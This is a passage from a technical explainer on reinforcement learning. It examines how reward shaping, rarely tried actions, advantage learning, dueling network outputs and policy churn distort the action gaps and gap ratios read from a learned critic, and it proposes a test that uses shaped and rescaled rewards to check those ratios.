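| Reward | Walk − leave | Coin − leave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped with potentials of 2 and 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Shaped with the optimal values, 4.5 and 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| True gaps for all three | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

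The first gap is smaller than the true gap by 0.9 × (5 − Φ(G)), the discounted difference between the corridor's value and its potential. Theorem A.1 of Tang and colleagues generalises this result. The error depends only on the part of the difference between the state values and the potential that varies between actions and that the features cannot represent. A potential equal to the state values removes the error, but someone who already knew those values would have little need for the approximation.

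Tang and colleagues' test uses a simulated taxi that earns a reward only for delivering a passenger, which happens in 4 of 2,400 combinations of state and action. Representing every later reward exactly takes 399 features. With the original reward, an agent that chose its actions by the approximate advantages barely improved on its starting policy until it had more than 280 features, and it became optimal only with all 399. Tang and colleagues then built potentials that left less for the features to represent, one each for 4, 16 and 64 features. With these potentials, the agent behaved optimally at all three sizes when the features were exact. When the features were learned, it achieved 47, 41 and 40 percent of the possible improvement, compared with about zero for the original reward. The potentials came from exact knowledge of the environment, which an observer seldom has, but the test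 shows that rewards with identical true advantages can lead to very different estimates.

### Actions the agent seldom tries

A critic learns about an action from experience, and a competent agent rarely takes bad actions. Suppose a table of estimates starts at zero, and the agent learns the full value of walking but never tries the coin. The apparent gap between the two is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 without shaping and 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 with the potentials of 2 and 10. The true gap is 3.5 in both cases. Shaping lowers walking's learned estimate by Φ(H) but doesn't change the coin's estimate, so the apparent gap stays the same only if the designer also lowers the initial estimates by Φ.

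Müller and Kudenko (2025) show how the initial estimates affect which actions the agent tries. If all estimates start at the same value, the first update after a step that doesn't end the episode raises the action's estimate only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ) × initial estimate

With initial estimates of 10 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is a reward of 1. Walking gives 0 without shaping, so its estimate falls and a greedy agent switches to the coin or to leaving. With shaping, walking gives 7, so its estimate rises and the agent walks again. The potential guides the agent as intended, but it also leaves the critic without data on the other two actions.

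Even a constant potential, which contains no guidance, can do this. Müller and Kudenko recommend shifting the potential by a constant instead of changing a network's initial estimates, which are hard to control. Two designers whose potentials differ only by a constant may therefore end up with critics that have learned about different actions.

Errors on rarely tried actions are also likely to be mostly underestimates. A greedy agent that overestimates the coin tries it and corrects the estimate, but one that underestimates it stays away, so the error can last. Gaps between the best action and its alternatives may therefore be too large more often than too small. In a network, an untried action's estimate can also drift as the agent learns about other actions, so the observer can't assume it still has its initial value.

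### Good behaviour with wrong values

An agent's success does not show that its gaps are right. Farahmand, who explained why agents can act well on poor estimates, made the argument precise for problems with two actions. Let g(s) be the gap between them in state s. A problem has action-gap regularity with constants c and ζ if, for every t > 0,

P(0 < g(s) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ

where s is drawn from the states that an optimal agent visits in the long run. A large ζ means that tiny gaps are rare. If no action value is wrong by more than ε, the return that the agent loses by acting greedily on its estimates satisfies

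loss ≤ 2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ)

The proof has three main steps:

1. As before, the agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε.
2. Each wrong choice loses at most 2ε, and such states make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the total. The average loss per decision is therefore at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ).
3. The factor C adds up these losses over time and allows for the agent visiting some states more often than an optimal one would.

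Suppose that gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that c and ζ are both 1, and that C is 10, its value when γ = 0.9 and the agent visits states as often as an optimal agent would. With errors of up to 0.05, the bound is 4 × 10 × 0.0025 = 0.1. Without any assumption about the gaps, the bound would be 1. Halving the errors divides the first bound by four but the second only by two.

Farahmand's example is a walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of computation, the error in the values shrank roughly in proportion to γ^k, and the loss in proportion to γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the value error to about 8 percent of its initial size and the loss to about 0.9 percent.

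The bound runs in one direction only. Small errors guarantee good behaviour, but good behaviour doesn't guarantee small errors. Here are two critics for the hub whose estimates are wrong by up to 1.7:

| | Walk | Coin | Leave | Choice | (walk − leave) / (coin − leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | walk | 4.5 |
| First critic | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0 | walk | 1.04 |
| Second critic | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0 | walk | 12.4 |

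Both agents behave perfectly at the hub, but the delayed gem looks worth about one coin judging by one critic's values and about twelve by the other's.

The sizes of gaps can affect behaviour when an agent's policy is too simple to choose the best action in every state. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) trains a policy to imitate the actions its critic rates highest, and weights each mistake by the estimated gap. If the policy can be right in only one of two states, with gaps of 5 and 0.1, it should be right in the first. We can infer from this choice that the agent's critic ranks the two gaps correctly, but the ratio between its estimates could be 50 or 2.

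### Learning rules that change gaps on purpose

Large gaps make an agent's choices more robust to error, so some algorithms widen them. Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, TQ(s,a), which is the expected reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Advantage learning, which goes back to Baird, lowers this target by a fraction α of the action's current gap. In the version of Bellemare and colleagues, the rule is

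new Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

where V(s) is the highest current estimate in s and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The effect on the gaps follows in three steps:

1. Bellemare and colleagues prove that V approaches V*. The target depends on the estimates only through V in the next state, so it approaches Q*.
2. Each update keeps only a fraction α of the estimate's previous deviation, so the estimate settles at a value Q̃ that satisfies Q̃ = Q* − α(V* − Q̃).
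3. Subtracting both sides from V* gives V* − Q̃ = (V* − Q*) + α(V* − Q̃), and therefore V* − Q̃ = (V* − Q*)/(1 − α).

Every gap grows by the factor 1/(1 − α), including the gap between two actions that are both worse than the best. With α = 0.5, all gaps double and all gap ratios stay the same. This differs from rescaling the rewards, because the state values don't change. An observer who calculated regret from the doubled gaps would find that the agent loses 9 by leaving the hub, although it would lose only 4.5.

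The consistent Bellman operator, the other main rule in the paper, is the one that treats an action as repeated if it leaves the agent in the same state. If p is the probability that it does so, the rule becomes

new Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − γp[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

This rule is advantage learning with γp in place of α, so by the same steps, it multiplies the action's gap to the best action by 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the factor is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. But p can differ between actions, so the rule can change the ratios between their gaps.

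Suppose an attempt to take the coin fails half the time and leaves the agent at the hub. Under the ordinary rule, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4.5 = 2.525, because the agent walks to the gem after a failure.

| Learning rule | Walk | Try for the coin | Leave | (walk − leave) / (coin − leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.5 | 2.525 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.55 | −4.5 | 1.78 |
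| Consistent Bellman operator | 4.5 | 0.909 | 0 | 4.95 |

The last row is the value of trying until the coin comes loose, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.909 = 0.909. Neither ratio is an error, because the rules are based on different continuations. The last row is more convenient for estimating the value of a coin, because the attempt in that row never yields a gem.

Both formulas agree with the original paper. For its cake example, where p is 0.5, Bellemare and colleagues calculate that the gap grows from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), an increase by the same factor. They also note that Baird's earlier form of advantage learning converges to the same values. Their general theorem covers any rule that lowers the ordinary target by at most a fraction α of the current gap, for some α below 1. Such a rule keeps an optimal action ranked highest and never shrinks the gaps between the best action and the others,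 but the theorem does not guarantee that it preserves their ratios.

The theorem also covers the "lazy" operator, which doesn't preserve ratios at all. It updates an estimate only when the change might affect the agent's choice, so the final estimates depend on where they started. In the original problem with α = 0.5, the coin's estimate could settle anywhere from −2.5 to 1 and the estimate for leaving anywhere from −4.5 to 0. Two runs with the same rewards could end with coin estimates of opposite sign, even though both agents walk.

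The paper's main experiments used 60 Atari games and changed only the learning rule of DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent of the time. Bellemare and colleagues made the games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action, instead of taking its new one, on a quarter of frames. They chose α on five games and ran ten trials per game, each with 100 million frames of training. Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 games and worse on one. A variant that also favours repeating actions was better on 35 and worse on one. In longer runs under DQN's original conditions, the median improvement was 8.4 percent for advantage learning and 9.1 percent for the variant, and the average improvements were 27.0 and 32.5 percent.

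Bellemare and colleagues also compared the critics along one recorded episode of Space Invaders. Both new rules produced much larger gaps than DQN, as intended, but also lower state values, which should not change under the exact theory. They suggest that DQN had overestimated the values and that wider gaps reduced this bias. If so, the new critics' gaps differed from DQN's by more than a constant factor, and multiplying by 1 − α would not convert one set into the other.

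Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that low discount factors cause problems because action gaps differ greatly in size between states, not because the gaps are small. Their method learns values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the gaps more similar in size. On a plain logarithmic scale, for example, the gap between 100 and 90 is the same as the gap between 1 and 0.9.

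### The advantage output of a dueling network

Some networks have an output labelled "advantage", which an observer might try to read directly. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) splits a critic into two streams. One produces a single number for the state and the other a number for each action, and the network adds them to get the action values. The aim was to let the network learn a state's value without learning about every action separately.

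Training constrains only the sum of the state and action outputs. At the hub, the streams could produce 4.5 for the state and 0, −3.5 and −4.5 for the actions, or 104.5 for the state and −100, −103.5 and −104.5 for the actions. Both give the same action values, so they fit the data equally well. Subtracting one raw action output from another gives the correct gap either way, but a single output or a ratio of two outputs is meaningless.

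Wang and colleagues considered two ways to fix the constant. Subtracting the highest action output sets the best action's output to zero, so the outputs estimate optimal advantages. They chose to subtract the average output instead because this made training more stable. They acknowledged that both streams are then off by a constant. With the average subtracted, the state stream at the hub settles at 1.83, and the action stream's three outputs settle at 2.67, −0.83 and −1.83. These are the advantages for the agent that picks at random at the hub, not the optimal agent.

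*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) therefore describes the outputs as a mean and residuals instead of a value and advantages. The mean also depends on how many actions the designer lists. If the hub had a second button for leaving, the state output would fall from 1.83 to 1.375 and the coin's output would rise from −0.83 to −0.375, though the coin would be unchanged. An observer can get proper advantages by subtracting the highest output in each state if the agent is greedy, or the average output weighted by the policy's probabilities if it is not.

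The architecture may also reduce errors in the action values. Wang and colleagues tested it in a maze small enough to compute exact action values. It learned about as fast as an ordinary network with 5 actions, but was more accurate with 10 or 20, where the extra actions did nothing. They reported the error in the values but not in the gaps.

### Estimates that change with every update

A critic's values also keep changing during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) counted how often the highest-valued action changes from one training update to the next. In two kinds of agent playing Atari games, it changed in about 9 and 6 percent of states after a single update. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the choice to change in 10 percent of states, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, about 5 percent of choices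 still changed per update after the agent's performance had levelled off.

Most of the changes were not swaps between equivalent actions. They persisted when the agent trained on a fixed set of data, and when it learned from complete returns instead of its own estimates. They became much rarer only when a linear function replaced the deep network, which suggests that updating a deep network on one small batch of experience disturbs its estimates for situations outside that batch.

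Small gaps explain part of the churn. Churn was lower where gaps were larger, and advantage learning reduced it substantially. Suppose each estimate at the hub fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap of 0.45 between walking and waiting would then have the wrong sign about 26 percent of the time, while the gap of 3.5 between walking and the coin would almost never change sign. The gap of 1 between the coin and leaving, which is the denominator of the ratio, would have the wrong sign about 8 percent of the time. An observer should therefore average gaps over many saved versions of the critic before dividing. Averaging reduces these fluctuations but leaves any error that all the versions share.

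Schaul and colleagues connect churn to an earlier finding that when a copy of a successful agent continued to train on data from the original, without acting for itself, its performance became unstable and could collapse. This matters to anyone who fits a new critic to an agent's recorded behaviour, because the critic can't correct a mistaken estimate by acting on it and collecting new data, as the agent could.

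### How to check a gap ratio

Shaping and rescaling give an observer a useful test, because the right answer is known in advance: the ratio should not move. If the observer can retrain the agent, the test has six steps:

1. Choose the state, the actions, the reference action and the continuation policy before looking at any results.
2. Train agents with the original reward, with several random potentials and with several reward scales. The potentials must be zero at terminal states, and the bonus must use the agent's discount factor. Turn off reward clipping and normalisation, which would add changes of their own.
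3. Repeat each version with several random seeds, using the same seeds for every version.
4. Average each gap over the last saved versions of the critic and divide it by the reward scale.
5. Compare the gaps between versions, using the spread between seeds as the yardstick.
6. Compare the critic's gaps with rollouts, which are test runs that start in the chosen state, take a given action and then follow the policy. Report an interval for the ratio as well as the estimate.

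Suppose the gap between walking and leaving averages 4.5 with and without shaping, but the gap between the coin and leaving averages 1.0 without shaping and 0.6 with it. With five seeds per version and a standard error of 0.1 for each average, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of at most about 0.14 unless the paired errors are negatively correlated, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The ratio of the first gap to the second rises from 4.5 without shaping to 7.5 with it, so at least one version of the critic is wrong. Fieller's method gives an interval for each ratio. The sample size is the number of training runs, because thousands of readings from one network share that network's errors.

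A sensible range for the test covers the potentials that a designer might use. The test would be too easy if the potentials were tiny compared with the values, and almost any network would fail it if they were enormous.

If no agent ever tries the coin, the versions may agree only because all their critics underestimate it in the same way. Rollouts can reveal this error because the tester chooses the first action. They also test the agent under study, whereas retraining tests only the method that produced it. Rollouts need a simulator that can start in any chosen state, and many runs if outcomes vary. For the agent that takes the gem half the time, the return from walking has a standard deviation of 2.25, so 100 rollouts give a standard error of 0.23. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 2,000 rollouts.

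The rollouts also have to measure the quantity the critic estimates. For Q-learning, that means following the best policy after the first action, rather than the exploratory policy. A critic trained by advantage learning with α = 0.5 should have gaps twice as large as those from rollouts, even if it is perfectly accurate.

Several studies have done parts of this test. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents, using ten seeds for each combination of reward and task. They chose their statistical tests in advance, but they measured learning speed and deaths. Tang and colleagues compared approximate advantages with exact ones in small environments. Bellemare and colleagues plotted gaps from three learning rules for one episode of one game.

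*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) comes close to the paired design. It trained agents to act as a broker in a trading game with a known mathematical solution. For the potential, it used the exact values from a version of the game without limits on trading speed. The agents in each of five pairs had the same initial weights, market data and training settings, and differed only in shaping. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping (95 percent interval −5.00 to 8.14), and results improved in three of the five pairs. Even with a nearly ideal potential, five pairs were too few to tell whether shaping helped or hurt. The study measured payoffs and errors in the chosen actions, but it did not measure action gaps.

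None of these studies ran the whole test or reported how much a gap ratio shifts when only the potential or the reward scale changes.
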